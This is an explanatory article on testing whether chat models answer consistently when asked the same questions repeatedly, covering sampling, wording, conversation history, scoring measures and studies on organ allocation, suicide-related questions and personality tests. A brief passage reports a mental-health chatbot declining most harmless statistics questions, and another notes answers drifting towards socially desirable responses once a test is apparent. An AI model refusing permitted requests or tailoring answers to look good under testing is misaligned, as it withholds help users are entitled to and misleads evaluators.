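# Measuring Whether a Chat Model's Answers Stay Stable When It Is Questioned Repeatedly on One Subject

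## What a repeated interrogation is and what counts as stability

Repeated interrogation is a method for testing chat models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer typed questions in ordinary language. An evaluator writes a fixed list of questions on one subject, asks the model the full list many times, and compares the answers to see whether they rest on the same principle each time. This does not show whether the answers are true, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

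The question has to be repeated because a chat model can answer it differently each time. The model normally builds its reply by drawing each word or part of a word at random from a weighted list of candidates. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat a single response as one realization of a random variable, like one roll of a die. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever 50 times, with no earlier context and at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words). It named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 45 times and *Abbey Road* 5 times. Someone who asked only once had a one-in-ten chance of taking *Abbey Road* for the model's favourite, and could not have known that it was the less common answer.

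One answer shows what a model can say but not how often it says it. People who build things with these models run into the same problem. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study that asked practitioners how they compare outputs, complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Evaluators want the distribution of answers, meaning every answer the model gives to a question and the share of the time it gives each one.

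### The steps of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a model reasons about scarce donor organs. (This example and its figures are invented.) She writes 12 questions, opens 10 fresh chats and asks all 12 in each, which gives her 120 answers. She labels an answer "need first" if its reasoning is based on who is sickest, "benefit first" if it is based on who would gain the most years of life, and "mixed" if it is based on both. Her 12 questions are the *question set*. One pass through them from an empty chat is a *session*, and one more answer to the same question under the same settings is a *repeat*. The principle behind an answer is its *framework*.

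*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a repeated interrogation. It gave nine models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and ran the whole series 60 times per model. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

**Choosing the subject and writing the questions.** The subject has to be narrow enough for one set of labels to fit every answer, and the questions have to be ones where different frameworks lead to different choices. If the sickest patient would also gain the most years, "need first" and "benefit first" pick the same person, and the choice alone doesn't show which framework the model used. Nine of the 14 kidney cases varied a single attribute and kept the others equal. The other five set attributes against each other, such as a 90-year-old who did not drink against a 32-year-old who had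 two drinks a day.

**Fixing the model and its settings.** The evaluator records the exact model version, the temperature and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions an operator can place before the user's first message. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of crisis conversations, is a good example of the detail required. It used no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 5,000 tokens (word pieces) per reply and no fixed seed for the random draws, and it recorded the version string returned with each reply.

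How an evaluator accesses the model is also a setting. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises evaluators to use the API, the interface through which software queries a model directly, because websites rarely let the user pick a version or a temperature and may carry over memory from other chats. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, sent 30 suicide-related questions to five models 100 times each, through both the API and the public apps. The models answered directly in 77.4% of cases through the API and 62.2% through the apps. For the riskiest questions, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%. An evaluator who tests through the API therefore has more control but can't assume that the app behaves the same way.

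The evaluator starts each session in a new chat so that earlier sessions can't affect the answers. In the organ example, all 12 questions in a session share a chat, so the model answers question 12 with its eleven earlier answers in context. The evaluator could instead open 120 chats and ask one question in each. Both methods are defensible, but they measure slightly different things, so she has to report which one she used.

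**Recording the answers.** Lin recommends keeping the complete raw text, date and settings so that others can relabel the answers later. Failures and refusals also belong in the record. If a model says "need first" in five chats and refuses to answer in the other five, an evaluator who throws out the refusals will report perfect stability.

Human readers or a second language model, called a *judge model*, label the answers under written rules, and the result can depend on those rules. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked their model to classify a borrower whose correct category was medium risk. In some replies, the model opened with "High risk", worked through the figures and then corrected itself. Those replies are errors if the labeller counts the first classification, but the model scored 100% on that prompt if the labeller reads to the end.

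The simplest summary of stability is the share of repeats that give the most frequent answer, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) computes from five runs per question. This share has to be calculated separately for each question, because a stable model and an unstable one can produce the same totals. Suppose the organ test asks 12 questions in each of ten chats and yields 90 answers labelled "need first", 20 "benefit first" and 10 "mixed". A perfectly stable model could produce those totals by answering nine questions "need first", two "benefit first" and one "mixed" in every chat. So could a model that answers each question "need first" in seven or eight of the ten chats and gives other answers in the rest.

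Even the first of those models changes principle between questions. Repeating the questions cannot alone show whether the change is sensible (perhaps the two odd questions involve a patient whom no transplant could save) or an inconsistency that recurs every time.

### Four things that can change an answer

When two answers to the same question differ, the cause may be random sampling, the wording of the question, the earlier turns of the conversation, or a change in the model or in the system that serves it. Testing for each cause requires a different experimental design.

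| Source of change | Design that isolates it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Identical questions in many fresh chats, close together in time | Wording, order, settings, model version |
| Wording | The same questionnaire with new phrasing, labels or order | Meaning of the questions, settings, model version |
| Earlier turns | Scripted follow-up questions within one conversation | Opening question, settings, model version |
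| Model or serving system | The same question set again over weeks and months | Wording, order, every setting the evaluator controls |

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model take the most likely word every time, reduces random variation but does not eliminate it. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the ratio was 0.24 with identical prompts and 0.57 with slightly reworded ones. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 even with identical prompts. The variation at temperature 0 arises partly because computers round their arithmetic, the rounding depends on the order of operations, and a server that processes many users' requests in batches can vary that order. The ratio counts a harmless paraphrase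 as a new text, so it measures changes in wording far better than changes in position. Two older models are also a weak basis for generalising, but it is still useful to know that the higher temperature increased variation in GPT-4o mini more than rewording did.

Psychologists call the first kind of stability *test-retest reliability*, which is how closely scores agree when the same test is given again. For a chat model, that means giving the same prompts under the same settings in separate sessions. They call the second kind *parallel-forms reliability*, which is how closely scores agree between versions of a test that are worded differently but mean the same thing. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that always picks the patient listed first will give the same answer whenever the prompt is repeated exactly, but will change its answer when the evaluator swaps the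 order of the patients.

Models often give different answers to parallel forms of the same moral question. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) changed their verdicts in 17% to 23% of comparisons when the question was asked in a different way that added no moral evidence, such as with the instructions in a different place.

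Earlier turns can affect a model's answers even when nobody argues with it. The kidney study kept all previous questions and answers in the chat, to match the human experiment it copied. When Dickerson and colleagues removed that history, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. In a real conversation, the user may also supply new information that justifies a different answer. If the evaluator adds that the kidney is incompatible with patient A, a switch to patient B is a *warranted update*. *Drift* is a change of framework that no new fact or sound argument justifies.

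The fourth source, and the hardest to see from outside, is that a provider can update a model without changing its name. Lin cites measurements of GPT-4 from March and June 2023 that differed substantially on several tasks. An evaluator who repeats a test after three months may be questioning a different model.

The designs in the table overlap in practice because random sampling affects all of them. If identical repeats already produce two dissenting answers in ten, getting two in ten after a rewording does not show that the rewording had an effect. Unplanned differences between batches can also affect the results. The kidney study includes a case in which two 32-year-olds differ only in that one has one drink a day and the other has two. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the heavier drinker every time at temperatures 0 and 2, but to the lighter drinker every time at temperature 1. Six of the nine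 models showed this same pattern. Sampling noise does not produce such a pattern, and a temperature effect that disappears in the middle of the range is hard to believe. Some difference in how the batches were run or recorded, such as the order of the two patients, seems at least as likely.

### Verdict, framework and correctness

An answer has a *verdict* (the patient it picks) and a *framework* (the reason it gives). Where an accepted standard exists, each answer is also correct or incorrect. Stability describes whether the verdict or the framework stays the same across a set of answers. Verdict stability, framework stability and correctness can each occur without the other two.

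Suppose one of the 12 invented questions includes a hospital rule that the liver goes to the patient with the higher urgency score. Patient A scores 31 and patient B scores 24, so the correct answer is A, whose need is greater.

- **Only the verdict is stable.** All ten chats pick B. Some argue that B will live longer, and others misread the scores and call B the sicker patient. Every answer is wrong.
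- **Only the framework is stable.** All ten chats argue from urgency, but the model misreads the scores in six of them. It picks A four times and B six times.
- **An answer is correct and nothing is stable.** One chat picks A for the right reason. The others pick B, propose a lottery or decline to choose, each with a different argument.

Published results show the same separations, though less cleanly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning mode on and off, and took three samples per scenario in each mode. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied between samples on 0 to 7 of the scenarios, and the ethical framework the model said it used varied on 4 to 22. Part of that gap arises because a choice among six frameworks has more room to vary than a choice between two verdicts. The framework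 a model names is also weak evidence of what its reasoning relied on. Still, an evaluator who recorded only verdicts would have missed most of the variation.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found the reverse pattern. They set the ethical stance in the prompt (duty-based, outcome-based or character-based), asked three versions of each scenario and translated the replies into formal logic to look for contradictions. In the worst combinations, up to 78% of the pairs of replies contradicted each other. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the three versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. Still, the result shows that naming a framework for a model does not guarantee stable conclusions.

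Stability is separate from correctness. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) tested older chatbots on Japan's national dietitian examination. ChatGPT and one mode of Microsoft's Bing chatbot were relatively likely to repeat the same answer across all sessions, whether it was right or wrong. Another Bing mode was accurate overall but did not reliably reproduce its correct answers. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) includes this distinction in its scoring by counting a question as stable when all three trials are right or all three are wrong.

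A stable framework also does little to predict accuracy. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stable reasoning was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than unstable reasoning. The difference was often statistically indistinguishable from zero, and for one model stable reasoning was less accurate. Most questions about who should get an organ have no agreed right answer, so the evaluator has to measure verdicts and frameworks instead.

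### Keeping to one subject

Keeping to a single subject makes the answers comparable. The same three labels apply to all 120 answers about organs, so a change from "need first" to "benefit first" means the same thing in question 2 as in question 11. If the questions also covered taxation and free speech, the evaluator would need a new set of labels for each subject, and a difference between two answers might only reflect a difference between the labels.

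Because the questions are all about donor organs, the result applies only to that subject. A model that holds to "need first" in all 120 answers may reason quite differently about housing queues, lying or punishment. Lin's review of psychological research on language models lists "domain undersampling" among the threats to valid measurement. Its example is a study that claims to measure moral reasoning but uses only trolley problems, the stock dilemmas about diverting a runaway tram.

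The same problem arises within a single subject. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the chat history, shuffled the cases or swapped the patients, the models' preferences changed almost only when the patients differed in their number of dependents. If the questions had covered only age and drinking, the models would have looked almost perfectly stable on the same tests.

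## Asking identical questions in many fresh chats

When an evaluator repeats identical questions in fresh chats within a few days, any differences between the answers probably come from random sampling or the serving system. Her scoring method partly determines how large these differences look.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose she asks a model one of her organ questions ten times and gets eight "need first" answers and two "benefit first" answers. The *share of the most common label* is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. *Agreement over all pairs* is the chance that two of the ten answers, drawn at random, have the same label. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The eight "need first" answers make 28 matching pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2) and the two "benefit first" answers make one, so 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.64. A question passes *unanimity* only if all ten answers have the same label, so this one fails.

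The measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives five "need first" answers and five "benefit first", while model B gives six "need first", two "benefit first" and two "mixed". B has a higher share of answers with its most common label (0.60 against 0.50), but A has a higher share of answer pairs that agree (20 of 45 against 17 of 45). This is because B's minority answers also disagree with each other, which lowers its pair agreement but doesn't affect the share of its most common label.

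Counting unanimous questions also leaves out the size of each split. On a ten-question test, model C is unanimous on eight questions and splits five to five on the other two, while model D splits nine to one on all ten. Both average 0.90 on the most common label, but C passes on eight questions and D on none. It isn't obvious which is more stable, because C's answer is unpredictable on two questions, while D has a small chance of an odd answer on any question.

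The number of repeats also affects stability scores. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving it in all ten of ten repeats, but less than a 1% chance of giving it in all 100 of 100. The share of answers with the most common label tends to be too high in small samples. If a model picks between two labels at random with equal probability, that share will average about 0.62 over ten repeats, because one label usually comes up more often by chance. The share of answer pairs that agree is the same on average for any number of repeats.

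### Consistent answers and correct answers

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles was true or false. They sent the identical prompt ten times per hypothesis, in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding.

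They reported that ChatGPT's responses were 80.2% consistent in 2024 and 86.8% consistent in 2025. These figures appear to be the share of hypotheses on which all ten answers agreed. In 2024, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 66.3% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, which adds up to 80.2%. In 2025, the figures were 72.9% and 13.9%, which add up to 86.8%. So in 2025 ChatGPT gave mixed answers to only 13.2% of the hypotheses, or about 95 of them. On average, the share of answers that matched the most common answer to each hypothesis must have been higher, between 93% and 99%.

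SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing* gives the wrong figure for ChatGPT's consistency, about 73% of cases. That is the share it got right all ten times. The correct figure is 86.8%, which also includes hypotheses that ChatGPT misjudged all ten times. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, is more careful, but its statement that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately" is easy to misread.

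The paper's abstract can lead readers to confuse accuracy with stability, because it calls consistency poor on the grounds that more than a quarter of cases had at least one incorrect answer. In 2025 that was 27.1% of the hypotheses, but ChatGPT was wrong every time on just over half of those, which is evidence of inaccuracy rather than instability.

Part of the stability came from ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true". In 2025, it was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. A program that always answered "true" would score 100% for consistency on this test.

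The repeats also may not have been independent. Cicek and colleagues say they repeated the prompt ten times but don't mention opening a new chat each time. In 2024, accuracy differed across the ten repeats by more than chance would normally produce (p = 0.002), though it only ranged from 75% to 78%. In fresh chats, a repeat's position in the sequence should make no difference. The result could be due to earlier answers left in the same chat, a change in the service between batches, or chance.

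### Thirty questions about suicide

In the study of suicide-related questions led by the research institute RAND, Cantor and colleagues used 100 repeats per question instead of ten. They put 30 questions to five models, reaching each model in two ways, and collected 30,000 answers.

The questions came from an earlier RAND study, described in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025). Thirteen mental health clinicians rated each question from very low to very high risk, based on how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. Researchers then coded 9,000 answers from three chatbots by hand. "Inconsistent" in the headline mostly refers to differences between chatbots and between risk levels. ChatGPT, for example, gave direct answers in 78% of its replies to the high-risk questions. A model could reach about that rate without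 changing its answer to any question, by always answering four of the five and never answering the fifth.

In the newer study, Cantor and colleagues tried to keep each run separate. A script typed the questions into the public apps, using an isolated browser session each time, and the researchers switched off memory and personalisation features where they could. They also collected 330 responses by entering questions by hand, and the results closely matched the scripted ones (a correlation of 0.985). Through the API, they used a temperature of 0.7 and, where possible, no system prompt. They tested all five models over the same three days in March 2026, which left little time for an update to change the results.

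GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, served as the judge model and sorted every answer into one of two classes. A *direct* answer gave specific information or guidance on the question. A *nondirect* answer was a refusal, a deflection or only a general safety message. The judge model received the question, its risk level and the answer, but not which chatbot had written the answer or whether it came from an app.

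To check the judge, two people labelled 300 randomly chosen answers and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the human labels on 289 answers, or 96.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89. Agreement was lowest on the high-risk questions, at 90%. The chatbots' answers also varied most on these questions, so labelling errors may account for some of the apparent spread. A second judge from a different company, Mistral, relabelled 250 of the GPT-5.3 answers and agreed with the first on 97.2%, which suggests that GPT-4o mini was not biased towards another OpenAI model.

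The table below gives the results by risk level. A "case" is one question put to one model 100 times by one route. It is unanimous if all 100 answers fell into the same class. The counts of unanimous cases come from adding up the published results for each question.

| Risk level | Questions | Direct, API | Direct, apps | Unanimous cases, API | Unanimous cases, apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 24.8% | 4.6% | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
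| High | 5 | 80.1% | 48.4% | 17 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Medium | 10 | 87.3% | 70.9% | 40 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Low | 5 | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99.1% | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In total, 222 of the 300 cases were unanimous, 125 through the API and 97 in the apps. The percentages of direct answers show little of this consistency. The 24.8% figure for very-high-risk questions is an average across questions, not the chance of a direct answer each time someone asks one. Through the API, no model gave a direct answer to the three most explicit questions, and all 743 direct answers came from the other three. In the apps, 125 of the 138 direct answers came from one question, and Gemini gave 83 of those. Most of the variation was between questions and between models, and repeats of the same question to the same model usually fell in the same class.

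In some cases, though, the answers varied from chat to chat. ChatGPT's app directly answered a question about how to get benzodiazepines 49 times out of 100. The least stable question was the only one that asked for a moral opinion, in which a user who feels out of options asks whether suicide can be justified. Answers to it varied in nine of its ten cases. Gemini's app answered it directly 52 times and ChatGPT's app 34 times, while Llama gave no direct answers through the API.

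That question also shows how little the direct label records. Both "no, never" and "perhaps, in a terminal illness" would count as direct answers, so a model could switch between those verdicts and its answers would still look unanimous. The label also can't reveal a change of framework or whether an answer includes a referral to crisis help, which 67.5% of direct answers to the high- and very-high-risk questions did.

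Nor does unanimity mean that the answer was a good one. When a user wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly 100 times out of 100 through the API and never in its app. A direct answer to a request like this can be the clinically appropriate one, as Cantor and colleagues point out. (Some of the app's nondirect replies may still have pointed to a helpline, because a refusal that mentions one can count as nondirect.)

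#### Comparing the apps and the APIs

To estimate the overall effect of using an app, Cantor and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. The method works with odds, meaning the chance of a direct answer divided by the chance of a nondirect one. It treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log odds = baseline + model + access route + risk level + question

The question term makes the regression "mixed". Each question gets its own adjustment because some questions draw more direct answers than others from every model. The method pulls extreme adjustments towards the average, so it can include questions that every model answered every time.

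Using an app instead of the API multiplied the odds of a direct answer by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.10. A question with an 80% chance of a direct answer through the API would have about a 26% chance in an app. The interval is probably too narrow because the regression treats 100 repeats of one question to one model as 100 independent observations.

A single figure for all five models also hides how much the effect differs between them. When the researchers allowed for this, Grok's predicted rate of direct answers was 78.2% through the API and 49.4% in the app, while Gemini's was 69.8% through the API and 74.3% in the app. In another version of the analysis, which let the effect vary with risk, the gap between the API and the app was largest for high-risk questions, at 24.2 percentage points, and not statistically significant for very-low-risk ones. The raw counts are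 a better guide here, because this version predicts 58.5% direct answers for high-risk questions through the API when the real share was 80.1%. The mismatch may arise because it assumes that each step up in risk has the same effect on the log odds.

In *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion about the apps. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users, many written as difficult edge cases. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources. Both findings could be right. Cantor and colleagues scored one reply to a one-line question, whereas Transluce scored longer conversations on 14 kinds of behaviour, and a filter that catches a blunt question may work much less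 well in the middle of a conversation. But the disagreement is a good reason not to extend the RAND result beyond single questions. Cantor and colleagues acknowledge that limit, and also note that their questions were few and only in English, and that their label does not measure how harmful an answer is.

#### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

The table below compares the three measures on real models, using the same published counts for the five apps. The last two columns are averages over the 30 questions.

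| App | Unanimous questions | Commonest label | Agreement over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27 of 30 | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 22 of 30 | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Grok | 19 of 30 | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| ChatGPT | 15 of 30 | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama | 14 of 30 | 93.9% | 90.6% |

The top three apps rank the same by either column, but ChatGPT ranks above Llama on unanimity and below it on how often answers matched the most common label. ChatGPT was unanimous on one more question, but its answers to several others were badly split, while Llama missed unanimity on many questions because of a handful of answers. The one-question difference is too small to justify choosing one app over the other.

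#### A second study with the same questions

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, the same 30 questions 100 times each. They collected all 12,000 answers through the API at a temperature of 0.7, and a judge model again sorted them into direct and nondirect.

GPT-5.1 answered 13.67% of the very-high-risk questions directly, compared with 0.17% for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-5. Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81 times out of 100. It gave only one direct answer in 500 attempts at the other five. As in the RAND-led study, the average over questions hid one exception. Over all 30 questions, GPT-5.1 had a mean of 67.7% direct answers and a median of 87%, a gap that suggests its rates on some questions were very different from its rates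 on the rest.

Ash never gave a direct answer to 20 of the 30 questions, so it was perfectly stable on those. It also answered very-low-risk questions, which ask for public statistics, directly in only 5.25% of replies. Whether that is caution or unhelpfulness depends on what the tool is for. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, and Ash is their own system. The paper is also a preprint, so its comparison between Ash and the other models needs an independent check. The conflict of interest is less likely to affect the repeat counts for the three GPT models.

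### Why answers vary at temperature zero

These studies used the apps' own settings or a temperature of 0.7. Rounding and batching can make answers vary even at temperature 0.

A model scores each candidate word by adding up very long lists of numbers. A machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100, the total is 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep many more digits, but the order of addition still changes the last ones.

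*LLM-42* (2026) describes how a server's software splits up sums differently depending on the batch size, for instance by cutting one long sum into pieces and adding the pieces at the end. The same question can arrive in a large batch one time and a nearly empty one the next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that the calculation can be repeatable for any given batch. However, the user cannot control which batch the request joins. Fixing the random seed does not help, since the seed controls only the random draws.

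The tiny difference usually has no effect because one word is clearly more likely than the rest. When two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. Each new word depends on the words before it, so one switch can change all the text that follows, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that benchmarks and judge models commonly rely on temperature 0 being repeatable, so the problem affects the tools for measuring stability as well as the models under test.

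Nicholson found that GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 had a ratio of distinct texts to runs of 0.24, or about seven different texts in 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that she ran on her own hardware, had a ratio of 0.09, or about two or three texts per prompt. A perfectly repeatable model would produce one text, for a ratio of 1/30 or 1/20 depending on the number of runs. Llama's variation is harder to explain, because she processed one request at a time with fixed seeds. The batch explanation predicts a single text under those conditions, so some other part of her set-up must have varied.

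She also measured how many words the answers shared, using *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. At temperature 0 with identical prompts, it averaged 0.89 for GPT-4o mini and 0.97 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it fell to 0.52 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for Llama.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether an answer has changed. Compare these three invented replies to an organ question:

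1. "Patient A should receive the liver because she is sicker."
2. "Patient B should receive the liver because she is sicker."
3. "Give it to A, whose need is more urgent."

The first two answers share nine of eleven words, a similarity of 0.82, but choose different patients. The first and third share two of seventeen words, a similarity of 0.12, but choose the same patient for the same reason. Nicholson acknowledges that her measures can miss real shifts in meaning. She points to earlier work that reports separate agreement rates for identical text and identical answers. An evaluator interested in principles would need to add a third rate for frameworks.

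Testing at temperature 0 can also hide instability. Suppose a model gives "need first" a 55% chance and "benefit first" a 45% chance, and the first word of its reply decides which one it argues for. At temperature 1, it will often change sides between chats. At temperature 0, it will nearly always say "need first", because the gap is too large for rounding errors to matter. The evaluator will then report that the model is stable, even though users of an app that runs at a higher temperature will get inconsistent answers. Repeats at temperature 0 are useful for checking the serving system, but finding out what users will see requires testing at the temperature they get.

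### One wording on one date

Asking an identical question in many fresh chats measures how much a model's answers vary for one wording at one time. That variation is the baseline for every other comparison, and the repeats are easy to run. Even if all the answers agree, they could still change with a different wording, which identical repeats don't test.

The RAND-led data may show an example of this. Four of the high-risk questions use nearly the same template, each asking what has the highest rate of completed suicide within a different category. Claude's app answered three of them directly in all 100 runs and never answered the fourth directly, so it was perfectly stable on each question taken alone. There may be a good reason for treating the fourth question differently, or a particular word in it may have triggered a refusal. More identical repeats would not show which explanation is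 right, so an evaluator would have to change the wording and see whether the answer changed too.

Testing took place over three days in March 2026, so the results also apply only to the apps as they were that week.

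## Repeating questionnaires with changed wording and order

Questionnaires make it easy to test the effect of wording because every answer is a number. An evaluator gives the model a statement such as "Worries a lot", called an *item*, and asks how well it applies, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Several items about one trait form a *scale*, and the model's score is the average of its answers. Some items, such as "Tends to be lazy", count against the trait, so the evaluator subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging. Questionnaires about values and political attitudes work the same way.

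If the questionnaire is only repeated unchanged, a model that answers 4 to every item will look perfectly stable, even though it has agreed both that it is lazy and that it does a thorough job. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Changing the wording, order or answer options shows whether a model's answers depend on these details, which shouldn't affect them.

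Order can only matter when the items are asked in the same chat. As the chat goes on, it also contains more signs that the items are part of a personality test. Contreras also cites an experiment in which models' answers shifted towards the socially desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the number of items grew.

Evaluators can also change the language, the labels on the answer options or the direction of the scale. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes an experiment that tried 2,500 combinations of instructions, items, language, labels and order. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) worded the same items three ways and concluded that models lack the stability people show on such tests.

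An older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), had more reassuring results. Moore, Deshpande and Yang at Stanford put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They found the models relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

### Shuffling and rewording a personality test

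Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million answers for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a test they call PERSIST. The paper was published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. According to the abstract, they tested 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used two standard questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on traits such as agreeableness, and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

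To test order, the researchers asked the items one at a time in a shared chat and repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders. To test wording, they had a language model write 100 versions of each item, and two of the researchers checked them. Both tests used a temperature of 0 to limit random variation.

They used the standard deviation to measure how much the answers to each item varied across runs. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A single item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth. An average of 0.3 could also come from a few very unstable items, for example if seven items in ten never changed and the other three each had a standard deviation of one point.

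The claim about very large models rests on few of them. Only one model in the order test, Llama 3.1 405B, had more than 400 billion parameters, because DeepSeek's larger models were used only in the reasoning tests. Variation fell as models got bigger, but bigger models also gave more extreme and more flattering answers. An answer already at 5 can only move down, and Tosato and colleagues point out that such answers could reduce variation without making the model more consistent.

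For the other changes, the paper tabulates directions and significance tests and plots the sizes:

- **Wording.** In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording the items produced more variation than reordering them. In the 19 smaller models, there was no significant difference.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping all the items in one chat, instead of opening a new chat for each, greatly increased variation in the smaller models and reduced it in the four larger ones. (Both versions of this test used reworded items.)
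- **Reasoning.** Variation was higher with reasoning on than with it off, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models it rose with the amount of reasoning.

The p-value for conversation history in the larger models is below 0.001. The signed-rank test that Tosato and colleagues used can't produce a value that low from only four models, so they must have compared individual items. The result is therefore good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

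Surprisingly, reasoning made the models' answers vary more between runs. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model writes a different justification in each run and then gives the answer that fits it. In most of the models, reasoning also raised the probability of the chosen digit, so they were more certain within each run. Part of the increase in variation may come from the temperature of 0.6, which these tests used because reasoning models work poorly at 0. At 0.6, a model that reasons makes many random draws before it reaches the digit.

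The items' human subject matter does not seem to cause the variation. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit a chat model, such as by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", and found no significant change in variation. They also had the models play characters. The abstract says that "misaligned" characters made answers more variable, but they tested two, one based on schizophrenia and one antisocial, and only the first had a significant effect.

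### Studies that found high reliability

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited 37 models as stand-ins for people in surveys. They gave each model profiles of real Lithuanian employees, listing details such as age, role and sector, and asked it to fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire as each employee would. To check repeatability, they gave 31 of the models the same 30 profiles 20 times each, without changing the wording or order.

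The audit summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeats for the same respondent differ much less than respondents differ from each other. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 reached 0.78, which the audit uses as the published figure for people. The comparison may favour the models, because people usually retake a questionnaire after days or weeks, when their views may have changed, whereas nothing happens to a model between two fresh chats.

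Contreras wrote a new questionnaire about things chat models do, such as refusing requests, adding disclaimers and giving more detail than the user wanted. It had 240 statements and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras gave every item to 25 models 30 times, each time in a fresh chat at a temperature of 1.0, and then grouped 100 of the statements into five scales according to which answers rose and fell together. The models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated with their scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every scale. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the models kept exactly the same relative positions.)

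These results seem to clash with PERSIST, but they come from repeating the same items in the same form. When the same two studies changed something, the agreement was much weaker:

| Study | Measure | Nothing changed | Something changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Average difference in an item's mean score | 0.05 points | 0.26 points (Lithuanian to English) |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Standardised shift in GPT-5.4's scale scores | about 0.09 (typical of all models) | 0.37 (minimal to high reasoning effort) |
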